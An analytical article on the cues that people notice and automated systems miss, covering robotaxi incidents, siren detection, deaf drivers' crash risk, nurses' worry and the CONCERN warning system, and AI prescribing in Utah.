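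Public accounts rarely give enough detail to show at what stage a car missed each cue. The cars' cameras probably recorded the lights, flares and cones that NHTSA listed, but they may have missed some of an officer's directions, because people at a chaotic scene shout as well as wave. Wansley told the *Times* that Waymo's cars can interpret police hand signals, but such signals figured in the company's recall a year later.

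The frozen cars seem to be a different type of failure. A car that stops because something is unusual has at least responded to the scene, but it blocks the crew's path. A human driver would see an ambulance trying to get through, or hear an officer shout "back up", and would move. An officer can sometimes get into the driver's seat and move the car, but not with Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

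These complaints conflict with the lesson of the Cruise collision. A rule to stay put after an impact would have spared the woman most of the dragging, but cars that stay put also block ambulances. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that moved off so quickly. A human driver can get out and look, or ask someone, before deciding whether to move. A robotaxi that can do neither has to choose between two general rules, each of which is sometimes dangerous.

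### What remote staff can perceive

Robotaxi companies try to fill this gap with remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere sees part of what the car's sensors record and helps it decide what to do. For example, the Zoox that drove into the smoke had already stopped, so a remote worker had time to look at the scene and guide it out.

At Cruise, the help arrived too late. The remote staff, contractors several hundred miles away in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, with video and sound that apparently ran slightly behind events. But the car had started moving again after less than two seconds, and it was already dragging the woman when they connected. Even faster staff would not have prevented this unless the car had waited for them.

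Remote staff also receive only some of a driver's cues, even when they connect in time. They can't feel a wheel go over something, smell smoke or lean out to look under the car, and they see only what the cameras capture. What they receive can change from one transmission to the next. According to Luu's notes, the first clip from the Cruise car had sound. The second, which arrived three minutes after the collision and lasted 14 seconds, was silent and did not include the dragging. The 45-second version that Cruise later showed to regulators had no sound either.

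Information can get lost between people, too. One of the contractors said they had heard the bump, and Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Yet Cruise's own incident team classified the event as a minor collision 20 minutes later. The first known internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, from an engineer who had looked at the data from the remote centre. He pointed out that the picture in the car's silent video moved up and down, which someone in the car would have felt as it happened, six hours earlier.

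A human can also make the wrong decision with the cues that do arrive. The *Statesman* reports that Waymo's cars have failed to stop for school buses with extended stop arms more than 25 times since August 2025. In at least one case, a remote worker told the car to pass the bus. The stop arm is visible, so the worker either didn't have a good enough view of it or didn't respond to it correctly.

Remote assistance also has a more basic limitation, which is that someone or something has to start the connection. If the car requests help only when its software detects a problem, it won't do so for a cue the software missed. In Kit Kat's case, the person who knew about the danger was standing next to the car and had no quick way to reach anyone.

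California has dealt with part of this problem. Since July 2026, state law has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice device that lets nearby emergency officials, such as police officers and firefighters, talk to a remote operator. Companies must also direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's request. The rules don't give a passer-by like Brigman a way to talk to the operator.

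A further law, signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2028 and is summarised by San Francisco's transportation authority in *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (SFCTA, 2026). It requires that emergency officials be able to shut down or move a car remotely. If a car blocks emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician, the company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle. Thirty minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait, so the fine does more to encourage companies to retrieve stuck cars than to build cars that notice an emergency scene in the first place.

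The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold US licences. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey criticised Waymo's use of overseas assistants, worrying that hostile groups could take over an overseas centre and control the cars. Someone who has driven in the United States may also be more likely to know what a school bus's stop arm means. But a worker in California has the same camera feed as one abroad, so moving the staff closer doesn't add a sensory channel.

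### Missing or unused?

The table shows where each of the main cues was most likely lost. Several of these classifications are judgements based on incomplete public evidence.

| Incident | Cue | Where it probably got lost | Type of channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | The bump as the wheel ran over the woman | The signal did not reach the collision software, or the software did not recognise it | Unused |
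| Cruise, 2023 | Her legs in the side camera's view | Detected briefly but not recognised | Unused |
| Cruise, 2023 | A collision with something that might be a person | Recognised, but the rule for side impacts allowed the car to move | Unused |
| Zoox, 2025 | A rider who falls beside the car | The software lost track of the person | Probably unused |
| Zoox, 2026 | Heavy smoke across the road | Not recognised well enough | Unused |
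| Waymo, 2025 | A woman who crouches and looks under the car | Detected as a pedestrian, but not as a warning | Unused |
| Waymo, 2025 | The cat under the car | No sensor underneath, and apparently no memory of where the cat had gone | Missing, unless the car had already detected the cat |

The remedies support this reading. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles after the collision, and both it and Zoox changed their software rather than their sensors. In a similar argument about Cruise, Koopman notes that the industry often bases its case for safety on better sensors and faster reactions, but argues that these provide only "the possibility of safety" unless the software can make sense of what the sensors record.

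A software remedy doesn't prove that a channel went unused, however, because software can also make a car more cautious to compensate for a cue it still can't detect. Suppose Zoox's sensors did have a blind spot for people lying at certain points beside the car. An update that made the car wait whenever someone had recently disappeared there would solve the problem without helping the car detect anyone in the blind spot. The recall report's wording, that the car "may not detect" such a person, fits either explanation. The remedy does show that the company didn't think it needed a new sensor.

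The failures most likely to reflect a missing channel are those where a human driver could have used what other people said or what they knew about the place. Brigman could have warned a driver in two words. The *Statesman* also reports that floodwater in San Antonio swept away a Waymo, which led to a nationwide recall. A local driver might have known that the road tends to flood, although a driver new to the area could also have seen the water and turned back.

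Another reason not to conclude that missing channels are rare is that investigators rely heavily on what the car recorded. They could tell that Cruise's software had overlooked the woman's legs because the legs were on video. A cue that no sensor picks up is absent from the recording, as it is from test data, so investigators may never learn that it was there. Published cases will therefore tend to include more unused channels than missing ones, whatever the true proportion.

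The public sometimes relies on outside evidence to learn what happened. In the Kit Kat case, people learned how long the cat had been under the car because a shop owner released footage from a camera above the shop's door. Companies do not always publish their own evidence. After one of its cars blocked an ambulance in Austin, Waymo declined to attend a public meeting of two city council committees. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company said it had already given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event.

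### How often does this happen?

These cases show that such failures occur, but not how often. The Quinn Emanuel report, as summarised by Luu, says that the October 2023 collision was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

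Austin's 25% figure is a share of reported incidents, not of trips or miles, so it could rise because other problems became less common. People are also more likely to report a car that blocks a fire engine than one that briefly hesitates at an empty junction. The 25% includes both ignored police directions and blocked traffic in general, and some of the blocked traffic may have had nothing to do with a cue a driver would have used.

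The crash counts in the same article can't be compared directly either. Since June 2025, Waymo had reported 113 crashes in Austin, Avride 24, Tesla 20 and Zoox two. Waymo has a much larger fleet, and Zoox had only recently begun testing its purpose-built cars there. Without each company's mileage, nobody can tell from these counts which cars are safest or whether any are safer than human drivers.

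Comparisons that account for exposure favour Waymo. The *Times* cites a peer-reviewed paper by the company that found far fewer crashes than with human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars are significantly less likely to cause serious-injury crashes, alongside a CNN investigation into close calls and disrupted emergency responses. *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* (Perez, October 2026) describes Waymo's record as improving, with caveats. But Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told the *Statesman* that the technology has not yet made roads safer.

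Even a very low crash rate would not show whether robotaxis miss cues that a human driver would use. A robotaxi doesn't get drunk or look at its phone, so it could avoid enough ordinary collisions to be safer overall while still failing in the rare cases where a driver would have felt a bump or understood a bystander. The crash rate combines these two effects and leaves out harm that involves no collision, such as blocking an ambulance.

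A company could estimate how often these failures happen by reviewing a random sample of trips, including those in which nothing appeared to go wrong. For each trip, reviewers would judge whether someone in the car would have noticed anything that the software did not act on. Sensor recordings might be enough for the cues they captured, such as the legs under the Cruise car. For cues they missed, the company would need other evidence, such as emergency dispatch records, street camera footage or accounts from people riding in the cars.

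## Does a driver need to hear?

Deaf people drive legally in the United States and elsewhere, so researchers can compare the crash rates of drivers with and without hearing. If hearing were essential, deaf drivers would crash far more often. Some studies have found that they crash more and others that they crash less, but none is good enough to settle the question. Many people do seem able to drive safely without hearing, probably in part because they know what they are missing and adjust. A self-driving car without a microphone won't adjust unless its developers design it to.

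### The hearing rule for truck drivers

The United States has a hearing standard for people who drive trucks and buses across state lines. A driver must either hear a forced whisper from five feet away with the better ear or pass an electronic hearing test, which allows an average loss of up to 40 decibels in that ear at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 hertz. The rule dates from 1970, and regulators changed it a year later to allow hearing aids.

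The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which is responsible for the rule, has granted exemptions case by case since 2013. In April, FMCSA (2026) published exemptions for 18 drivers in one notice and 12 in another. The agency relied on a 2008 evidence review, which found no studies of hearing loss and crash risk among commercial drivers. Studies of ordinary drivers did not support the idea that hearing loss makes crashes more likely.

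FMCSA also checked each applicant's driving record, and all 18 drivers had safe histories. They must report any crash within seven days and may not drive a bus with passengers across state lines. Choosing people who had already driven safely is a sensible way to grant exemptions, but it makes these drivers a poor sample for learning about deaf drivers in general.

FreightWaves' *Should FMCSA lift restrictions on deaf drivers?* reports that occupational physicians worry deaf truckers could miss emergency vehicles and signs of a mechanical fault. The worry is reasonable, but a truck cab can be so noisy that a driver with normal hearing misses the same sounds.

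### Why the crash studies disagree

The most careful of the older studies found a higher accident risk for deaf drivers, but only among men. *The Totally Deaf Driver in California, Part I* (Coppin and Peck, 1963) compared deaf and hearing drivers of the same sex and similar age, annual mileage, occupation and area of residence. Deaf men had 1.8 times the accident rate of hearing men, although their records of traffic violations were similar. The study found no significant difference among women. In 1976, federal regulators cited it as a basis for keeping deaf drivers out of interstate trucking.

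Differences in mileage don't explain the figure of 1.8, because the researchers matched the drivers on mileage. Deaf drivers in California drove significantly more than hearing drivers, which gave them more chances to crash, so a simple count of accidents per person would have made deafness look more dangerous than it was.

The difference between men and women is harder to explain. If deafness itself caused the extra accidents, deaf women should have had more accidents too, unless the men drove more in heavy traffic, where hearing may matter more. The deaf drivers also tended to be poorer, and very few of them had taken formal driving lessons. Either could have contributed to the extra accidents, and matching on occupation would only partly have corrected for them.

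Age can distort the comparison in the other direction. Studies from the 1960s in Colorado and Washington, DC found fewer accidents among deaf drivers, but the deaf drivers were older than the hearing drivers, and older, more experienced drivers tend to crash less. Neither study adjusted for mileage. An earlier report from Pennsylvania counted one minor accident among 600 deaf drivers in two years, less than a twentieth of the rate for other drivers in the state. Deafness can't plausibly make anyone 20 times safer, so the low rate is probably due mostly to which drivers the state knew to be deaf, or how it recorded accidents.

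The highest estimates come from Gordon and Pearson (2016), in *Preliminary Analysis of Roadway Accident Rates for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Drivers*. Records from the Rochester Institute of Technology and its college for deaf students suggested that deaf and hard-of-hearing drivers were about three times as likely to have an accident. In national crash data, these drivers were between 1.5 and 9 times as likely to be seriously injured or killed, a range too wide to be much use. The campus figure is more precise, but drivers at one university are a narrow group, and without mileage data we can't tell whether the deaf drivers there simply drove more.

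FMCSA's *Investigating the Safety and Training of Commercial Motor Vehicle Operation* (2024) reviewed the literature and interviewed audiologists, driving schools and experts on Deaf culture. It found no clear evidence of a higher crash risk among deaf commercial drivers, but also too little data to calculate the risk, partly because nobody knows how many deaf people drive. The driving schools largely agreed that once they had taught their first deaf student, teaching others was not much harder than teaching hearing students.

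"No clear evidence of added risk" is therefore a weak finding. A large effect would probably have shown up more consistently by now, but a 20% or 30% increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How drivers make up for lost hearing

Deafness has no obvious effect on crashes, most likely because deaf drivers compensate for it. Austroads' *Relevance to the driving task*, guidance from the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, notes that most people who are hard of hearing are aware of their hearing loss, and so tend to drive more cautiously and rely more on sight and vibration.

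Rapoport, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *An International Review of Motor Vehicle Collision Risk with Medical Conditions*, found that hearing loss in older drivers was associated with collisions only in combination with poor eyesight. The risk was about 1.5 times as high when the driver also had trouble seeing detail, and 2.4 times as high with trouble seeing contrast. This fits the explanation that people with hearing loss depend on their eyes to make up for it. However, poor eyesight is dangerous in itself, and the review found few good studies.

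Drivers may also not compensate fully for hearing loss. In *The Association Between Hearing and Driving Performance Among Older Adults*, Marottoli, Doyle and Wallhagen (2025) gave 494 drivers over 70 a whisper test and a road test. Those who made more mistakes on the whisper test did slightly worse on the road test. Austroads says compensating may be harder in a commercial vehicle, because the driver is already watching displays and monitors.

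Drivers who lose a sound they are used to may be in more danger than drivers who have learned to manage without it. When Florida banned train horns at night, the affected crossings had 115 collisions between trains and road vehicles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration, which would have expected about 39. During the day, when trains still had to sound their horns, collisions at the same crossings did not increase. Many drivers may not have known about the ban, and so may have taken silence to mean that no train was coming, a mistake a deaf driver would not make. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody compared deaf and hearing drivers at these crossings.

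A self-driving car without a microphone can't detect a siren around a blind corner, and it won't slow down in case there is one unless its developers make it do so. Recordings of hearing drivers contain few examples of this caution, because those drivers could hear when no siren was near and didn't need to slow down for one.

Developers could instead copy deaf drivers and have the car watch for other vehicles pulling over or for flashing lights reflected in windows. This only works if the software can interpret these cues. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill with simulated traffic around an emergency vehicle. The simulation has cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and motion sensors but no microphones. The siren is just a setting, and when it is on, the other vehicles make way.

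Five vision-language models classified each of 105 videos, filmed from the front of an emergency vehicle, as normal, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate model got 70% right by labelling every video normal, so it detected none of the near misses or collisions.

Zhu and colleagues also tested seven trained models that predict where vehicles will go over the next five seconds. The best was off by 1.88 metres on average, while a simple rule that assumes every vehicle keeps its current speed and direction was off by 1.44 metres. None of the models had extra training for these scenes, so a robotaxi company could probably do better. Still, the results show that cameras alone don't guarantee a system will understand how traffic reacts to a siren.

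### Microphones in Waymo and Tesla cars

The more direct solution is to give the car a microphone. Waymo was already using sound in 2017, when it brought its new minivans to a test day with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. The cars recorded sirens at different speeds, distances and angles while emergency vehicles followed, passed and led them. Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* says the minivans could hear twice as far as the company's previous cars and the software was learning to tell where a siren was coming from. It gives no distance in metres, so outsiders can't compare the claim with published research.

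Tesla started later and uses microphones inside the car. In late 2024, it began asking owners to share audio to improve siren recognition. According to the release note reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15*, the car makes a short recording when it recognises an approaching emergency vehicle. If it recognises the vehicle by camera, the recordings will mostly contain sirens from visible vehicles, and the training data could lack examples of hidden ones, for which sound is most useful.

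Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Start Using Audio and Vision in FSD V13.4* reported that Tesla planned to feed sound from the interior microphone to its driving software. By the time Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the cars were using sound to detect sirens. Notebookcheck's *Tesla Model Y has new wipers move in robotaxi mode* describes a video in which one pulled over for an ambulance before the passengers noticed the siren. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) confirms that the cars use both cameras and sound to detect emergency vehicles, but neither the plan nor the Notebookcheck article reports how often they miss one.

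An interior microphone has to pick up the siren through the car's body and over any music or conversation. With only one microphone, the software also can't locate the siren by comparing when the sound reaches different microphones. Not a Tesla App suggests that the software could use the Doppler effect, which makes a siren sound higher as it approaches and lower as it moves away. That could help show whether an ambulance is getting closer, but not whether it is on the left or right. The effect is also small. At 50 km/h, an approaching siren sounds about 4% higher than a stationary one, and a siren's pitch rises and falls even when it is stationary.

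### How well can a car locate a siren?

Published road tests suggest that a siren is fairly easy to detect but much harder to locate. For *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Sun, Liu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu put two four-channel microphone units, each costing less than $100, on the roof of a self-driving car. They recorded a second car with a siren as both drove around a city, and used precise positioning to work out where the siren was. The table shows results at several distances.

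| Distance to siren | Sirens detected | Average error in direction | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 100% | 15° | 8 m |
| 20–30 m | 99.6% | 14° | 10 m |
| 40–50 m | 98.5% | 26° | 11 m |
| 60–70 m | 96.0% | 36° | 11 m |
| 90–100 m | 95.2% | 59° | 34 m |

A random guess would be wrong by 90° on average, so the system's estimate of direction at 100 metres was only rough. An ambulance closing at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in about seven seconds and the last 30 in about two. A car with this system would therefore usually detect a nearby siren several seconds before it could locate it. Slowing down would be sensible in the meantime, but the car may have to wait until the direction is clearer before pulling over or stopping at a junction.

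Sun and colleagues don't report a separate false-alarm rate, but their other results imply a minimum. The system detected at least 95.2% of sirens at every distance, yet it classified only 94.4% of all clips correctly, including those without sirens. If both figures describe the same version of the system, it must have reported a siren in more than 5.6% of the clips that had none. Each clip lasted half a second, so a car that reacted to every detection would respond to a siren that wasn't there at least once every nine seconds on average. A practical system would have to wait for several positive clips in a row, which would leave less warning time.

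Siren detectors can also do much worse on recordings from a source they weren't trained on. *Frequency Tracking Features for Data-Efficient Deep Siren Identification* (Damiano, Dietzen and van Waterschoot, 2024) describes two detectors trained on one collection of recordings and tested on another. The paper uses the F1 score, which penalises both missed sirens and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Both detectors scored 0.98 on new clips from the first collection, but only 0.79 and 0.86 on the second.

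More data of the same kind did not always help. When Damiano and colleagues trained the weaker detector on the full collection instead of nine clips, its score on the first collection rose from 0.87 to 0.98, but its score on the second stayed at about 0.78. Sirens and background noise differ between countries, so a company should test its detector in a new country before expanding there.

None of these tests measured how much earlier a car detects a siren that is behind a building. The closest evidence is from the Delft experiment, where microphones gave more than a second's warning of ordinary cars around blind corners. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second. But Schulz and colleagues found that the method depended heavily on the shape of the street. When they trained it on one type of street and tested it on another with the car moving, accuracy fell to between 53% and 56%.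 A siren is much louder than a passing car, so it should be easier to detect, but its echoes could still make it seem to come from the wrong side.

The number of microphones was less of a problem. With the car stationary, the best arrangement of seven was about as accurate as all 56, and each microphone cost about a dollar.

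## What do clinicians notice that a medical algorithm does not receive?

Clinicians notice many things that never enter the electronic record. A patient's skin may look grey, their breath may smell sweet, or they may keep plucking at the sheets. A man who strode into the clinic last month may now hold on to the furniture, and his daughter may say he isn't himself. Most medical algorithms work from the record, so they receive these cues only if somebody measures them or writes them down.

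Some of the cues are slight. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) mentions a patient who turns paler while needing a little more oxygen each time, and another whose blood pressure takes longer than before to recover after a nurse turns them in bed.

Nurses write down some of what worries them, often as comments next to the numbers, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* reports that their colleagues rarely look at these comments. Software that reads only the numbers also leaves the comments unused, even though they are in the record. A channel is missing, rather than unused, when nobody writes down what they noticed, such as a smell.

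Many hospitals use early warning scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure. The best known is Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS). *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* points out that someone having a heart attack can score below 5 on NEWS while showing other signs that call for emergency care. NEWS also raises many false alarms. A nurse has reason to call a doctor after seeing that a low-scoring patient is sweating and frightened, or to wait after seeing that a high-scoring patient is comfortable.

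### Nurses' worry

Hospitals often let nurses call for urgent help simply because they are worried, even if the patient's vital signs look normal. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't always clear what "worry" means here. A 2015 review led by Gooitske Douw, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, found 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry and sorted them into 10 groups. Nurses frequently reported worrying before any vital sign had changed. But all the evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient later collapsed may remember more worry than they felt at the time.

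The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS) turns nurses' worry about a patient into a checklist of nine indicators: breathing, circulation, shivering, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's feeling of getting worse, and anything else the nurse observes. Several overlap with vital signs. For example, a monitor can count breaths, but a nurse also notices how hard the patient is working to breathe.

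*The fifth vital sign* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) measured nurses' worry as it happened. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic rated every patient from 0 to 4 at the start of each shift and again whenever their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The study collected 93% of the expected forms, covering 31,159 patient-shifts and 3,185 patients.

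The ratings predicted transfers to intensive care well. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of being transferred. This rose to 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% after a 4. The area under the curve (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing) was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on how finely the researchers divided the rating scale. Reviewers who didn't know the ratings looked at 492 cases in which nurses had suspected a deterioration, and agreed with the nurses in 77% of them. Agreement was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for those with more experience.

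These figures don't show how much of the nurses' accuracy came from cues outside the record, because the nurses also knew the vital signs. Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that the nurses must have used something besides the vital signs, because their ratings did better than most published early warning scores. But those scores were tested on other patients in other hospitals. A fairer test would compare nurses' ratings with the predictions of a model that has all the recorded data on the same patients, much as Alur and colleagues did for doctors deciding whether to admit people with bleeding in the gut.

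A nurse's worry can also help cause the outcome it predicts. The nurses called a doctor or other senior clinician in at least 93% of the cases in which their worry rose to 2 or more, and some of those calls will have led to a transfer that would not otherwise have happened. The study could also miss patients who got worse unnoticed and then recovered on the ward, because the reviewers looked only at cases that a nurse had flagged.

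The study also found that a cue can get lost between a nurse and a doctor. Even when a nurse's worry reached 4, the highest rating, the clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases, compared with 29% at a rating of 2. Some of these patients may not have needed a visit, but a clinician on the phone hears only the nurse's description, and software that reads the chart may not receive even that description.

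A nurse's impression may still be useful when patients wear more sensors. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* examined surgical patients who wore wireless monitors, and found that a worry checklist could still help identify those who developed complications. Among these patients, nurses were often worried because the patient had reported feeling worse. A wearable sensor can't detect that. A hospital could have staff ask patients how they feel on every round and record the answers, but some patients would be too confused to answer or would say they were fine.

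### Doctors' first impressions in the emergency department

Emergency doctors often have to judge how ill someone is before any test results arrive. Their first overall impression, called "clinical gestalt", draws on the patient's face, posture and movement as well as what the patient says. It matters particularly for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because delayed treatment makes death more likely. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* reviews earlier scores that used vital signs and laboratory tests to detect serious illness, and reports that they performed inconsistently or worse than clinicians' judgement.

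*Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, a prospective study, followed people who arrived with signs of infection. The doctors' impressions identified bacterial infections more accurately than three standard blood markers, NEWS or a triage scale, but were much less useful for predicting who would die. Doctors may be better at recognising what is wrong now than at predicting what will happen later. Treatment also complicates the comparison, because patients who look likely to die usually get more of it and may survive as a result.

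Like the nurses, these doctors had more information than sight and smell gave them. They could ask when the fever started and whether anyone else at home was ill, and a form could have recorded both answers. Their advantage over a blood marker therefore came partly from conversation, and software could gain some of that advantage by asking the same questions.

### Charting as a proxy for worry

The CONCERN system, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, infers registered nurses' worry about a patient from work they already do. This avoids the extra paperwork of asking them to rate every patient on every shift. Nurses who feel uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more down, and each check appears in the patient's record.

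Every hour, the software checks the previous 24 hours of a patient's record for care beyond what the ward requires. The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, a 2025 trial report in *Nature Medicine*, gives two examples. A nurse might measure vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires it every six. Or a nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate is around 60 when it is usually around 90.

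The software also considers timing, since a check at an unusual hour is more likely to mean that something caught the nurse's attention. It then applies the models that best fit the patient's situation, such as being five hours into an intensive care stay on a Friday night. The developers trained the models on about 217,000 hospital stays to identify patterns that tended to come before death, cardiac arrest, sepsis or transfer to intensive care.

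The system shows each patient's score as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. Clicking the icon shows which factors produced the score. The system has no sensor for pallor or restlessness. It relies on a nurse to notice them, and reports the change in the nurse's behaviour.

The timing of entries in a patient's record alone carries a good deal of information. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists a 2021 study in which an algorithm classified deteriorations using only the times at which staff recorded vital signs, comments, orders and notes.

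### Did CONCERN save lives?

Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN for a year in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They randomly assigned 74 units either to show the score or to continue usual care, and analysed 60,893 stays. The table counts only the first serious event in each stay.

| First event | Units with CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
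|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |

Deaths fell from 0.95% of stays to 0.55%, which NEJM Journal Watch expresses as one death prevented for every 250 patients. This difference probably exaggerates the benefit because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the other group had only nine. The 36% figure adjusts for whether a patient was in intensive care, so it is the better estimate.

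The increase in transfers could be good, since earlier transfer gives doctors more time to act, but it could also make the fall in deaths look larger than it was. According to the 2024 preprint, the analysis stopped following patients at their first serious event, so someone who moved to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and roughly 100 more transfers than expected in the CONCERN units. This method of counting could explain part of the benefit, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly all of those extra patients would have had to die after their transfer.

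A separate analysis listed by Columbia University counts against this explanation. Among 1,013 hospital stays with an unplanned transfer from an ordinary ward, patients from CONCERN wards were less likely to die in hospital than those from usual-care wards. However, the death rate could also have been lower because the system led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill.

The preprint reported that CONCERN shortened hospital stays by 11.2%. However, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a correction published this year that puts the reduction at about 4%.

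Yin and colleagues also reviewed other randomised trials of hospital surveillance systems. Systems based on predictive models showed no clear effect on deaths. The pooled odds ratio, which does not include CONCERN, was 1.22, with a plausible range from 0.61 (a large benefit) to 2.31 (serious harm). The review suggests that accurate predictions may not help much if nobody acts on them, or if clinicians have already noticed the problem. CONCERN might do better because it gives doctors information that only the nurse had, but one trial in two health systems during the pandemic is not enough to be confident of that.

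### If nurses chart differently

CONCERN depends on nurses choosing what to record. If a hospital gave every patient a wearable patch that entered their vital signs every five minutes, the record would contain far more measurements, but their frequency would no longer reflect how worried the nurse was. If an AI note-taker wrote up every bedside conversation, the number of notes would no longer reflect it either. Patients would be observed at least as closely as before, but the software would have lost its proxy for the nurse's worry.

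Smaller changes could mislead the system too. If a ward starts requiring checks every two hours instead of every six, the extra entries could make all its patients look worrying. If the ward is short of staff, a nurse who is worried about a patient may have no time to write anything, and the software could treat the lack of entries as a sign that the patient is well. The second error is more dangerous because it is most likely when nurses are already struggling to keep up.

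The score could also change the behaviour it depends on. A nurse who sees a red icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks help to keep the icon red. A green icon might have the opposite effect. The developers expected that charting might change in response to the system, and planned to update the model every three months. They checked its performance at the first site before starting at the second, decided that it needed no changes, and used the same version throughout. That is reassuring about a one-year trial, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform in a hospital that later automates its charting.

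As a safeguard, CONCERN compares the amount of data for each variable with historical levels and emails the team if something looks wrong. This should catch the sudden jump in measurements that a wearable patch would cause. It would be less likely to catch a change in what the entries mean if their number stayed about the same, as might happen if software took over routine checks on a fixed schedule while nurses stopped making extra checks.

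Charting also varies between hospitals, and even during one patient's stay. The approach still appears to work fairly widely. Columbia University lists a 2025 study that reproduced it with data from 208 US hospitals, although the leaders of the CONCERN research co-wrote that study. But a hospital with unusual charting habits would be wise to retrain or at least recheck the model before relying on it.

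Rossetti leads the CONCERN research and also chairs an initiative by AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, to reduce the time clinicians spend on documentation. Hospitals can reduce documentation without losing the information CONCERN uses if they automate the entries nurses have to make for every patient and keep a record of what nurses did by choice. They could also ask nurses for a quick worry rating, as the Mayo Clinic study did. This takes a little effort, but the rating's meaning doesn't depend on how often anyone measures blood pressure.

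Combining nurses' behaviour with measured values might make a model less dependent on either. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination, which Columbia University's summary describes as potentially valuable. If charting habits changed, such a model would still have the patient's heart rate and blood pressure, but it would not receive the pallor that made the nurse look more closely.

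### Reading an X-ray without the patient's history

A radiologist may never meet the patient, so the gap between what the radiologist and the software receive is narrower. It consists mainly of the clinical history, which includes why the doctor ordered the scan, what symptoms the patient has and what happened before. A shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has had a fever for three days.

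In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities from a chest X-ray alone, or from the X-ray with this history, an AI prediction based on the image, or both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the full dataset includes 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays.

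The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI predictions did not help on average. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises two reasons the researchers gave. Radiologists gave the AI predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both came partly from the same image. If a rib casts a misleading shadow, the radiologist and the software may well both misread it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The history comes from outside the image, so it can correct an error that both would otherwise make.

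Researchers can easily leave out the patient's history when they compare people with AI. *OmniMechanism Design* uses only the readings made without it, partly because supplying it could add costs. That is reasonable for studying when to consult a radiologist, but such readings will tend to understate what a radiologist contributes in a hospital, where the history is usually available.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

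Another way to deal with missing cues is to choose a task that needs few of them. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system evaluates a patient's symptoms and recommends medication without an in-person visit. The system therefore can't feel whether a lump is deep or tender, or notice anything that patients don't think to report.

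Utah's AI acne pilot limits the harm a missed cue can do. Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Acne is also largely visible and seldom urgent, so a missed cue will usually matter less than it would for someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain. It can still matter if the rash isn't acne, or if the patient is much more distressed about it than their answers suggest.

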